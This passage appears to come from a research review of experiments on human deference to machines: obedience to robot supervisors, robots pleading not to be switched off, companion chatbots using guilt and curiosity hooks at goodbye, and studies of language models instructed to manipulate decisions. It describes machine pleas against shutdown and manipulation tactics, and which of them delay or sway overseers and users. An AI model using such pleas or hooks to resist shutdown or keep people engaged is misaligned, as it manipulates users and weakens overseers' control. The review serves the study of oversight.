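|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming files for 80 minutes | 46% | 86% | Boredom |
| Later tedious task | 63% | 75% | Boredom |
| Eighteen embarrassing tasks | About 45% | About 45% | Stress and shame |
| Shocks up to 150 volts | 90% | 90% | Apparent harm to a person |
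| Waiting for a signal | 64.3% | 63.9% | $1.20 |

People obeyed the machine least in long, dull tasks, including the search through radar images. These tasks give people time to wonder why they are listening to a robot and to find out how little it can do if they stop. The coin rule required only 12 seconds of patience. The shock experiment escalated in small steps, so there was no obvious moment to refuse. An approval request usually takes a few seconds, so the short tasks are the better comparison for a single click. The long tasks are better evidence of whether people would accept an agent as their supervisor for a whole shift.

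The result of each comparison depends as much on the human as on the machine. A man in a lab coat has more claim to run an experiment than a small robot does, but an anonymous website user has hardly more claim to set rules than ChatGPT. Some of the variation in results therefore comes from how much authority the researchers gave the human.

How wrong an instruction is doesn't explain the pattern by itself. In the shock experiment, people obeyed a robot and a professor equally when told to hurt someone, but in the research by Lanz and colleagues, people obeyed an AI supervisor less than a human one when the instruction was unethical. These findings may not conflict, because the shock experiment had 40 participants and could not have ruled out a gap of 10 or 15 points. Lanz and colleagues provide stronger evidence on whether people resist unethical orders more when a machine gives them. The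 shock experiment is still good evidence that many people will obey such orders from a machine.

The comparison with a human also leaves out the figure that matters most to an overseer. If the same people would behave the same way without a command, the baseline cancels:

P(obey machine) − P(obey human) = D(machine) − D(human)

The result shows the relative strength of the two commands, but not how much either one raised compliance. Equal obedience of 90% could mean that each command raised compliance by 90 points, if nobody would have pressed all ten switches without a command, or by 10 points, if 80% would have pressed them anyway. All five experiments in the table compared a machine with a human, and none compared either with no command.

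Few people would probably do these tasks without an order. Hardly anyone would choose to rename files for 80 minutes, and without a rule most people would take the coins quickly. Milgram's participants mostly avoided giving severe shocks when they could choose. Approval requests are different because reviewers approve most of them anyway, and no experiment here measured whether an order makes reviewers approve more of the harmful ones.

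### Borrowed authority

A robot in a laboratory gives orders partly on behalf of the researchers who built the experiment, invited the participants and put it in charge, so people who obeyed the robot may have been obeying the researchers. In the file-renaming study, participants were told that they were helping the engineering department test its new robot. When the robot said "We need more data", "we" included the people who wanted the data. According to UM Today, the researchers noted that participants may have shifted the authority from the robot to a person.

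The coin experiment has the same ambiguity. ChatGPT had supposedly chosen the rule, but the researchers presented the rule in their own instructions, beside the payment terms. People may have thought that even the robot at the exit represented whoever managed the building.

Milgram's results show that an experimenter can transfer authority to a substitute, although it usually loses strength. When the experimenter left, 22.5% of people continued to the end, and 37.5% did when he left recorded instructions. When he put an apparent fellow participant in charge, 55% continued, although that person had no expertise and no position except the one the experimenter had just given him. A machine could presumably receive authority in the same way.

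The evidence on whether robots get their authority from the people behind them is weak. If people obey a robot because they think a person is directing it, they should obey a remote-controlled robot more than an autonomous one, but Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no such difference. However, their groups were small, and researchers had also put the supposedly autonomous robot in place. A better test would give everyone the same order from the same machine and vary only what they knew about who had put it in charge.

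The authority a machine gets from an employer may be stronger than any authority tested in these experiments. Participants could walk out of the laboratory and never see the robot again, but an employee who defies an agent that management has put in charge may worry about a bad review or losing their job, even if the agent can't affect either. Some experiments have found that robots persuade people better as peers than as bosses, but a robot in a laboratory doesn't have an employer's power behind it.

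Companies can also use their authority to protect the reviewer. If management has told the reviewer to reject any deletion that looks unsafe, an agent that orders one is contradicting the people who put it in charge. When Milgram's two experimenters gave opposite instructions, only 4 of 20 people continued to 450 volts. The reviewer would need to know about management's instruction before the agent's order arrives, and to believe that management will stand by it when a rejected request delays the work.

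## Pleas not to be switched off

A machine can plead without being in charge. Pleas not to be switched off matter most for oversight, because switching a system off is an overseer's last resort. Researchers have tested such pleas mainly with robots, usually with a hidden operator triggering scripted lines.

### The robot that said it was scared

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all of them students, spend about ten minutes with the small humanoid robot Nao. Participants believed they were testing a new algorithm as they planned a week of activities with the robot and answered its questions, such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot was sociable with some participants, joking about a pizza as big as itself and saying it looked forward to its birthday. It was purely functional with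 the others and confirmed each answer in neutral terms.

After the tasks, the experimenter said through a loudspeaker, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." Nobody had mentioned this option before. The robot stayed silent with 42 people and begged the other 43 not to switch it off, adding, "I am scared that it will not brighten up again!"

Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 left the robot on. Only one of the 42 in the silent group did. The plea's effect is therefore

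D = 13/43 − 1/42 = 0.302 − 0.024 ≈ 0.28

or 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 42. Whether the robot had been sociable or functional made no clear difference to the decision.

This is good evidence that a plea can cause deference, but the deference wasn't wrongful, because leaving the robot on harmed nobody and the experimenter had offered participants a choice. Not all participants understood it as a choice, though. On a scale from 1 (a request) to 5 (a free choice), they rated the experimenter's sentence 2.9 on average, and their ratings varied widely.

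The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it because it expressed fear, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they left it on because they had the choice, two were curious whether it would keep interacting with them, two worried about doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Pity was the most common reason, but a few people may have been unsure what the experimenter wanted or how the robot worked.

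### A longer pause after a functional conversation

Most people who heard the plea switched the robot off anyway, but took longer to do it. The times below run from the end of the experimenter's announcement, or the end of the robot's objection, to the first attempt to switch it off. They exclude everyone who left the robot on.

| Earlier conversation | Robot stayed silent | Robot objected |
|---|---|---|
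| Sociable | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Functional | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

The plea added about ten seconds to people's hesitation after a functional conversation, but only about one second after a sociable one. Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest over the sociable robot. They suggest that people who had heard the robot joke about pizza were used to personal remarks, while the others suddenly had to make sense of an emotional outburst from something they had taken for a tool.

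That explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. The standard deviation in the slowest group was 15.4 seconds, larger than the group's average, so a few very long pauses probably account for much of the difference. If the finding holds up, an agent that has sent only terse status reports for months could delay its shutdown longer with a sudden plea than a chatty assistant could.

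People found the sociable robot more likeable, and those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards, but liking it didn't explain how long they waited to switch it off. Attitudes to technology mattered more. People with strongly negative attitudes to robots, or with little enthusiasm for technology, switched the robot off about equally fast whether or not it objected. This is a small problem for oversight, because people who choose to work with AI systems are probably more enthusiastic about technology than most.

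### When a person has ordered the shutdown

An earlier experiment, reported in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), had a very different result. Participants played the code-breaking game Mastermind with iCat, a 38-centimetre-tall robot with an expressive face. Its suggestions were either clever or poor, and its manner was either agreeable or disagreeable. According to the instructions, participants would have to switch the robot off after the game, which would erase its memory and personality forever.

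After eight minutes, the experimenter told participants over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off. It immediately began to beg. The switch was a dial that slowed the robot's speech as the participant turned it, much as HAL's speech slows when the computer is shut down in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. All 38 people whose results the researchers analysed turned the dial to "off".

People took an average of 34.5 seconds to switch off the clever, agreeable robot and 11.8 seconds to switch off the robot that was neither. These times aren't comparable with those of Horstmann and colleagues, because they run from the experimenter's instruction until the dial reached "off" and so include much of the begging. There was no silent robot for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the delay the begging caused. All 38 people switched the robot off despite the begging, though with a sample that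 small, the true share who would leave it on could be as high as about 9%.

People also continued in a harsher experiment, in which Bartneck, Rosalia and colleagues (*Robot Abuse*, 2005) repeated Milgram's shock procedure with a Lego robot as the learner. All 20 participants went up to the highest voltage, compared with 40% of Milgram's when the human learner sat in the same room. Many did so despite feeling sorry for the robot, which protested with lines such as "That was too painful, the shocks are hurting me," according to Improbable Research's *Abusing robots* (2013).

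These three studies suggest that a plea works when stopping is optional and fails against a clear human order. The shock experiment is the weakest support for this. People may have continued because an experimenter told them to, or because they didn't believe a Lego robot could suffer, and the experiment had no comparison group that could choose freely.

### A direct test of plea against order

*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) came closer to testing this explanation. In the study, 106 Hungarian students talked with Nao in English about a route across a board of 21 picture tiles. The experimenter told them beforehand to switch the robot off when they finished. As they were about to do so, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

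A human order to switch the robot off did not reliably override its plea. Despite the order, 35 people (33%) left the robot on, about the same share as when Horstmann and colleagues merely offered the choice.

| Study | What the experimenter said about switching off | Left the robot on after its plea |
|---|---|---|
| Horstmann and colleagues | Offered it as an option after the tasks | 13 of 43 (30%) |
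| Őrsi and colleagues | Ordered it before the task | 35 of 106 (33%) |
| Bartneck and colleagues (2007) | Announced it before the game and ordered it afterwards | 0 of 38 |

Őrsi and colleagues counted 35 people (33%) as not switching the robot off because they told the experimenter either that they didn't want to or that they didn't know what to do. The experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, then assured them that switching it off was safe and wouldn't harm the robot. The paper's description implies that they all then switched it off, so many of them may have been checking the instruction rather than refusing it. In the 2007 experiment, people were alone with the robot and had no experimenter in the room to ask.

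There was also no group whose robot stayed silent, so some of the 35 might have hesitated even without the plea, perhaps because they had never handled such a robot. The results from the silent-robot group in the German study make it unlikely that many would have.

The timing of the order may explain why the two experiments that included one had different results. Bartneck and colleagues gave the order seconds before the begging started, while the Hungarian students received it before the task. An earlier order may seem out of date once something unexpected happens, and people can reasonably wonder whether the person who gave it knew that the robot would object. The order in the 2007 study was more like the prods used in the obedience experiments, though the experimenter gave it only once. The original paper states that nobody forced or further encouraged people to switch the robot off, although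 Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reports that an observing scientist forced them to.

Other differences could matter as much. The iCat's lines were protests at being switched off, while Nao's described a fear. People could turn the iCat's dial gradually and turn it back, but Nao's button had no halfway point. The 2007 participants also had eight minutes to get used to the idea of switching the robot off, while the German students had no warning. But the iCat was supposedly about to lose its memory for good, which should have made its plea more persuasive, and it was still the one that everybody switched off.

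Studies from different countries and years can't show which of these differences was responsible. A proper test would randomly assign people to four groups, in which the experimenter either gives an order or makes an offer and the robot either pleads or stays silent. If the explanation is right, the plea should have a much larger effect after an offer than after an order. A fifth group could hear the order again after the plea, to test whether a reminder is enough. Őrsi and colleagues mention a 2019 study by Spatola in which a robot protested against a human request, but note that it didn't report how many people switched the robot off.

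Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence suggests only that a human order given beforehand doesn't reliably protect people against a plea, while a fresh order or reassurance at the moment of decision seems to work well. An overseer who has standing instructions to shut a system down, but nobody to consult when the plea comes, is therefore less protected.

### Why being in charge didn't help much

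Őrsi and colleagues also varied people's relationship with the robot. Some supervised its moves, some worked with it as equals, and some only talked with it. The share who didn't switch it off was 28% among supervisors, 34% among equals and 36% among those who only talked, differences that could easily be due to chance. Supervisors who rejected the plea did so faster, and those who accepted it took longer to decide. Supervising the robot seems to have made its plea feel more out of place without making people much more likely to reject it.

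Feelings during the experiment better predicted who left the robot on. People were more likely to leave it on if they reported more tension over its statement or less comfort in working with it. Pity may therefore only partly explain why pleas work, since a strange request can also make people anxious about doing the wrong thing. But people described their tension after deciding, and some may have felt tense because they had just disobeyed the experimenter.

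The evidence on attitudes is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. In a direct comparison, negative attitudes to robots did not differ between people who switched the robot off and people who didn't. A link appeared only in a statistical model that the researchers chose from several because it fitted best.

### Robots that protest a command

A robot can also object to its task. In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz had students tell a Nao robot to knock down towers of aluminium cans. The students had just watched it place the last can on the red tower and say how proud it was. They had to get the robot to topple at least one of the three towers, and the researchers told them that more was better.

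In one condition the robot obeyed every command, and in the other it resisted when a student chose the red tower. At the first command it said it had just built the tower, and at the second it said it had worked hard on it. At the third it said "Please, no!", knelt and made sobbing noises. It obeyed the fourth command, walking slowly towards the tower with its head down.

All ten students whose robot obeyed knocked down the red tower, compared with six of the ten whose robot protested. The gap of 40 percentage points is large, but the groups were tiny. The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction they predicted, and found a 0.04 probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large. The more common two-sided test gives 0.09.

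Two later experiments make the finding more convincing. In the second experiment, 13 more students heard the same protest, and 7 or 8 of them spared the tower (the paper gives both counts). In the third, a different robot objected on the builder's behalf, and 7 of 14 spared the tower. This objection, though no longer a plea, seems to have worked about as well.

In the first experiment, students rated their comfort in ordering the robot to destroy the red tower at 5.0 out of 9 when it protested and 8.5 when it didn't. But discomfort didn't determine what they did, because students who went ahead despite the protest felt about as uncomfortable as those who gave up. Some tried to bargain by offering to help rebuild the tower, although the instructions listed only four commands that the robot could understand.

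In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues then tested whether the protest needs a humanlike body. One group commanded a Nao, and another commanded an iRobot Create, a wheeled robot modified to be about as tall. The red tower stayed standing in 4 of 13 sessions with the Nao and 3 of 14 with the Create. Appearance had no significant effect, but with so few people the true difference could be 40 percentage points. The result still counts against the idea that a plea needs a face or limbs, which matters for software agents, since they have neither.

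People's decisions were more closely related to what they thought the robot was supposed to do. When asked on a nine-point scale whether the robot was supposed to knock down the red tower, those who spared it averaged 3.9 and those who toppled it averaged 7.7. The instructions had left this open, since toppling one tower was enough. People may have spared the red tower because they didn't think toppling it was part of the job, or they may have decided this after sparing it. Five of the six who explained why they had spared it mentioned guilt or the robot's distress. The sixth doubted that the robot would ever obey.

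That last reason could matter for oversight even though it has nothing to do with emotion, because an overseer who concludes that a system won't respond to a command may stop giving it. Repeating the command four times was enough in these experiments, but the students couldn't have known that.

Across all the groups in which the robot protested, about 40% of people spared the tower. As in the German switch-off study, they lost almost nothing by giving in. Nobody has shown that 40% would also give in when the task was important, such as deleting files despite an agent's protest. Briggs and Scheutz saw protest as a useful way for robots to talk people out of unethical commands. They also warn that displays of emotion could steer people into doing harm, and the experiments give no reason to think that people respond only to justified protests.

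### A shutdown that looks like a death

Switching off a machine can be unpleasant even when it makes no plea. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were interested. A researcher then asked them to turn it off to stop it overheating. For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally would, and the arm collapsed, while for the other half the arm slowly folded in on itself before shutting off.

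Of the 20 people who saw the arm collapse, 17 described this in negative terms such as "dying", while 17 of the 20 who saw it fold used neutral terms such as going to sleep. The paper doesn't report anyone refusing to press the switch, or how long people hesitated. The collapse came too late to affect that decision, but an operator upset by one shutdown could put off the next.

However, guilt about a machine doesn't necessarily stop people from acting. Oberlender and Erel cite an experiment in which researchers asked people to destroy a robot with a hammer. Those who destroyed a "smart" robot felt guilt and shame afterward.

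A calmer shutdown is an easy improvement, but it may make people slower to switch the robot off. People who saw the arm fold rated it as more likeable, more intelligent and more alive than people who saw it collapse. In the 2007 experiment, people took longest to switch off the robot that was both clever and agreeable. A designer who wants operators to act without delay might do better with a plain status light than with a robot that appears to fall asleep.

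### The users who pleaded for GPT-4o

The largest public dispute over switching off an AI system involved no plea from the machine. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected. Some said the new model was worse for their writing or other work, and others described losing a friend or companion. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and the company restored it within days. Altman also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

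On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Users protested again, but this time the company kept to its date.

The protests delayed the withdrawal by about six months but didn't prevent it. Attachment was only one reason for the delay. People who relied on GPT-4o for work also wanted it back, and OpenAI had an interest in keeping paying customers. No comparison can show how much each of these motives contributed. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure probably understates demand because free users could no longer select the model.

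In the robot experiments, the person who felt sorry for the machine also controlled the switch. GPT-4o's users couldn't keep the model running themselves, but they could complain publicly and cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI's managers could therefore have had good reason to bring it back even if they felt no pity for it. Training overseers to resist pleas would not reduce this kind of pressure.

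OpenAI was replacing one product with another, so a six-month delay did it relatively little harm. A company that had to withdraw a dangerous model would have a much stronger reason to ignore protests, but it might not be able to give users two weeks to say goodbye.

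## Guilt, fear and curiosity in chatbot conversations

Few people will hear a robot beg, but many users of AI companion apps get a similar message when they say goodbye. These apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and most earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their makers gain when people stay longer. Leaving a chat is a much smaller decision than shutting down a system, but it is easier to study, and chatbot experiments have involved thousands of people rather than dozens.

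### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then wrote something like "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times on each app, and two people judged whether each of the 1,200 replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user in the chat.

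PolyBuzz did so in 59% of replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, did so in none. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish. The share across all 1,200 farewells is 31%.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, and another fifth pressed the user for an answer. Others hinted that the user would miss something by leaving, or described holding the user back by force.

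The audit doesn't show why the chatbots respond this way. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and many characters on such apps are written by users. Some clingy replies may therefore reflect a character's personality rather than a company's decision to keep people online. The chatbots can also use these tactics only when a user says goodbye. In records from three chatbots, only 12% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye, although more than half of the longest conversations did.

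### Six replies to the same goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then saw an on-screen instruction to send a goodbye. Jessie sent one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average further messages |
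|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Goodbye and take care" | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Curiosity hook: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint: "Grabs you by the arm" | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Needy plea: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

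All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. On average, the curiosity hook added 82 seconds (*d* = 1.02) and the needy plea added 26 (*d* = 0.38). Times for the plea varied widely, with a standard deviation of 91 seconds, so most people probably left quickly while a few stayed for several minutes.

The paper describes the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement, which amounts to three or four extra messages. The ratio is so large because people who got the neutral reply sent almost nothing. Some of the extra messages were unavoidable, since anyone who wanted to hear Jessie's "one more thing" had to write back and ask.

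The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while the other five gave people something to respond to. People may have stayed partly because it feels odd to ignore a remark that invites a response, whatever its emotional tone. An unemotional question such as "What are you doing this afternoon?" would have been a useful comparison.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Participants then rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when Jessie replied. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which tests whether a message raised a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly stayed longer or wrote more.

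Curiosity helped to explain the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Anger helped to explain why people wrote more after every manipulative reply, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that angry people sent a sharp reply and then left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects. The needy plea seems to have made people less curious about what Jessie would write next, which shortened their stay.

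Anger complicates the measure of engagement. Reactance normally leads people to refuse, and some of these participants refused by writing back. One answered the arm-grabbing message with "weirdo...", which counts as engagement but is the opposite of deference.

The finding on guilt is weaker than the experiment's size suggests. The researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings, and people rated their feelings from memory after the chat. Some may also have been embarrassed to admit feeling guilty about a chatbot. But if guilt had strongly influenced people, its effect should have been clearest after "I need you!", which had the smallest effect of the five replies.

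Politeness better explains why the needy plea worked. The researchers read 250 of the conversations, 50 for each manipulative reply, all from people who had sent at least one more message. About 43% replied politely, 31% out of curiosity and 15% negatively. After the needy plea, 54% were polite, 21% pushed back and only 2% were curious. One participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Even after the arm-grabbing message, 44% were polite, and one offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST."

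Politeness differs from guilt because a polite person can follow a social rule without feeling that leaving is wrong. The media equation predicts that people are automatically polite to computers. But the researchers didn't ask participants to rate how obliged they felt to be polite, so the mediation analysis couldn't compare politeness with curiosity and anger.

In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and imagined getting it from an app. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale, averaging 46 for a neutral reply, 43 for the curiosity hook, 70 for the needy plea and 74 for the restraint. People rated the hook as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't seem to resent the app for it. Companies have the most reason to use the hook because it kept people longest and provoked the least resentment.

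### Delaying a decision or reversing it

In the conversations the researchers read, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. The curiosity hook made them leave later, but there is little sign that it changed their minds. The experiment could hardly have detected a lasting change, because the chat closed after ten more minutes regardless of what people wanted.

In the robot experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, some people left the pleading robot on, and others only took longer to switch it off. The main result of the chatbot experiment is a delay, so the results of the two experiments shouldn't be combined as if they measured the same thing.

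The harm from a delay depends on what the machine does in the meantime. If an agent is deleting one file a second, an overseer who hesitates for 82 seconds loses 82 files. If the agent has already stopped and is waiting for an answer, the same delay does almost no harm. However, every extra message gives the agent another chance to persuade the overseer, so a delay can lead the overseer to reverse their decision.

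An appeal to curiosity is harder to dismiss than a plea because the promised information could matter. If an agent writes, "Before you stop me, there's something you should know about the backup," a careful overseer has good reason to read on. Waiting for the information is sensible if the overseer can pause the agent first.

Participants said goodbye because the screen had told them to, so they had no personal reason to leave. Someone with a train to catch might have ignored the hook. But most participants also had little reason to stay, since they had finished the time they were paid for and didn't know that staying would earn them a small bonus.

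### Does instructing a model to manipulate change more decisions?

A much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), directly measured changes in people's decisions. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, and was randomly assigned to one of three groups.

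The first group chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to push them towards one side and to use manipulative cues. In the second group, the model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was told not to deceive people or invent facts. The third group used no AI and read cards with one-sided arguments.

Participants rated their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers then gave them two chances to act on that opinion. In the policy study, for example, people could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. The groups were fictitious, but participants didn't know that.

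The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, by exaggerating or inventing dangers
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- "othering and maligning", or blaming and disparaging an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception

None of these is an authority cue, so the study can't show whether emotion works better or worse than authority. The closest is casting doubt on institutions such as the news media, which weakens a rival source's authority without claiming any for the model.

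A second language model counted the cues, but only in the policy conversations. The instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies containing a cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. It made much less difference to what people did:

| Policy study | Model told to manipulate | Model given only a goal | Cards, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not applicable |
| People who started on the other side and switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
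| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Talking to either model changed more minds than reading the cards. But telling a model to manipulate people increased petition signing by only about 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 6. Participants were randomly assigned to a model, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation. The small difference is a little surprising, since the other model had been told to stay honest and the manipulative one hadn't.

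About 70% of the manipulative model's replies contained none of the eight cues, so the result shows only that adding some manipulation to an ordinary argument made little difference. A conversation made up entirely of guilt and fear might have a different effect.

The instruction to manipulate made a clear difference in 3 of the 12 comparisons between the two models, which covered three topics and four outcomes. The largest gap was among people who initially preferred the other health supplement. The model told to manipulate got 55% of them to switch, compared with 41% for the other model and 46% for the cards.

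The second model did unusually badly on health, so manipulation may not be the reason. It was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences, and people rated it less knowledgeable and less helpful than the manipulative one. The researchers suggest that built-in safeguards on health topics may have made the conversations dull. Since nobody counted the cues in those conversations, the instruction may simply have produced a livelier chatbot.

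### A hidden aim with and without psychological tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, using GPT-4o and 233 participants. Participants imagined choosing a product, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

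One agent tried to help. A second had a hidden aim to steer the person towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics, including guilt trips, charm and false urgency. The paper gives two different figures for some product results, so the table includes both.

| Agent | Shifted to a harmful option, products | Shifted to a harmful option, emotional problems | Mentioned signs of influence, products |
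|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% or 35.8% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% or 62.3% | 42.3% | 13.2% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% |

The hidden aim raised harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points, but the list of tactics did not raise them further. The list may have made the agent's influence easier to detect, since more people noticed signs of it in the product scenarios. The 30-point figure somewhat overstates wrongful deference because the comparison group received good advice rather than none.

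Each group had only about 40 people, so the list could have raised or lowered harmful shifts by ten points without the experiment detecting it. The second agent was also free to manipulate people. Its instructions were to consider the person's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, so it may have found many of the same tactics without the list. The experiment shows that a model can mislead people without being given a list of tactics, but it doesn't show that the tactics are useless.

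The study also provides little evidence about guilt, because the agent with the list used guilt trips in only 2.4% of its replies about products and 5.1% of those about emotional problems. It used "pleasure induction", a tactic meant to make people feel good, in 30% and 46%. A person who guards only against begging and threats could easily miss this tactic.

### Did fear and guilt backfire?

Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs during the conversations, while disparaging an out-group and casting doubt on institutions were associated with more.

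These correlations don't show that fear and guilt backfire. The model may have turned to guilt or fear after a participant had already started resisting, just as the experimenter in the obedience experiments used the fourth prod only after a participant had resisted the first three.

The correlations may also be less reliable than they look. The researchers didn't correct for multiple tests. With eight cues and four outcomes there are up to 32 correlations, and one or two would pass the usual threshold by chance. They also revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

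Counting the cues was difficult too. The language model that counted them was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with ordinary human raters on only 57% of a harder set. Experts agreed with the model only slightly more often than with those raters, so people may disagree about what separates a fair warning from an appeal to fear.

When researchers assign persuasion strategies at random, a person's earlier resistance can't affect which strategy the model uses. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 responses, the researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, which included arousing emotion and making people think about how they would regret not acting.

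Each of the eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Factual information about the issue had the smallest effect, and a mixture of all the strategies had the largest. The emotional and regret strategies each raised it by 16 to 21 points.

Emotional appeals therefore don't generally backfire, at least when the request is to sign a petition. The experiment tested emotion as a broad strategy, so fear or guilt could still be less effective than other feelings. Emotional appeals also had little advantage over the other strategies, which fits the other results. Once a capable model is trying to get someone to act, its choice of tactic seems to matter less than whether the person talks to it at all.

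The strategies that changed people's opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Facts were among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Similarly, a reviewer inclined to approve a request may need only a little prompting, and asking afterwards whether the message was convincing would not detect that influence.

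### What a long relationship might add

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who talked once with an unfamiliar chatbot. People usually feel guilty towards someone they are close to, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt might work better after a longer or more intimate relationship. In one experiment, they had 1,160 people chat with Jessie for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The length made no difference, but ten extra minutes is too little time to form a close relationship, and the experiment tested only the curiosity hook, which depends least on affection.

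The best long-term evidence is a four-week trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In it, 2,028 British adults talked with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", ranging from cold and formal to warm, personal and full of claims about its own feelings.

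In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a 100-point scale, but the novelty wore off, and by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Yet over the same month, people reported more sadness when conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI.

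About 23% of participants grew sadder about parting with the AI while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency. The warmer versions produced roughly one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them. A message sent just before a shutdown would reach these users when they are most reluctant to part with the AI, even if they no longer enjoy the conversations much.

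At the end of the trial, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. In a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked with the AI only once, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which implies a rate of about 28%. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so other differences could have contributed. Saying goodbye is also a polite way of accepting that something is over, so it doesn't show that participants refused to end it.

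After a month, people who used the warmer versions had also become somewhat more likely to believe that AI can be conscious and feel pleasure or pain, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale compared with users of the colder ones. A single conversation had no such effect. Someone who thinks an AI might suffer has more reason to take its plea seriously, so long use could make pleas more persuasive even to users who feel no affection for the AI.

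Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put people off. This fits the poor results of "I need you!" among strangers, and it suggests that begging could weaken a bond that an agent had built by being friendly. Regular use doesn't necessarily create a strong habit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use the companion app Replika or play word games for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming.

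Neither trial tested whether people would give in to a plea. The closest evidence comes from *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 young adults whose current or past romantic relationships with AI companions had lasted from a month to two years. Most also shared parts of their chats.

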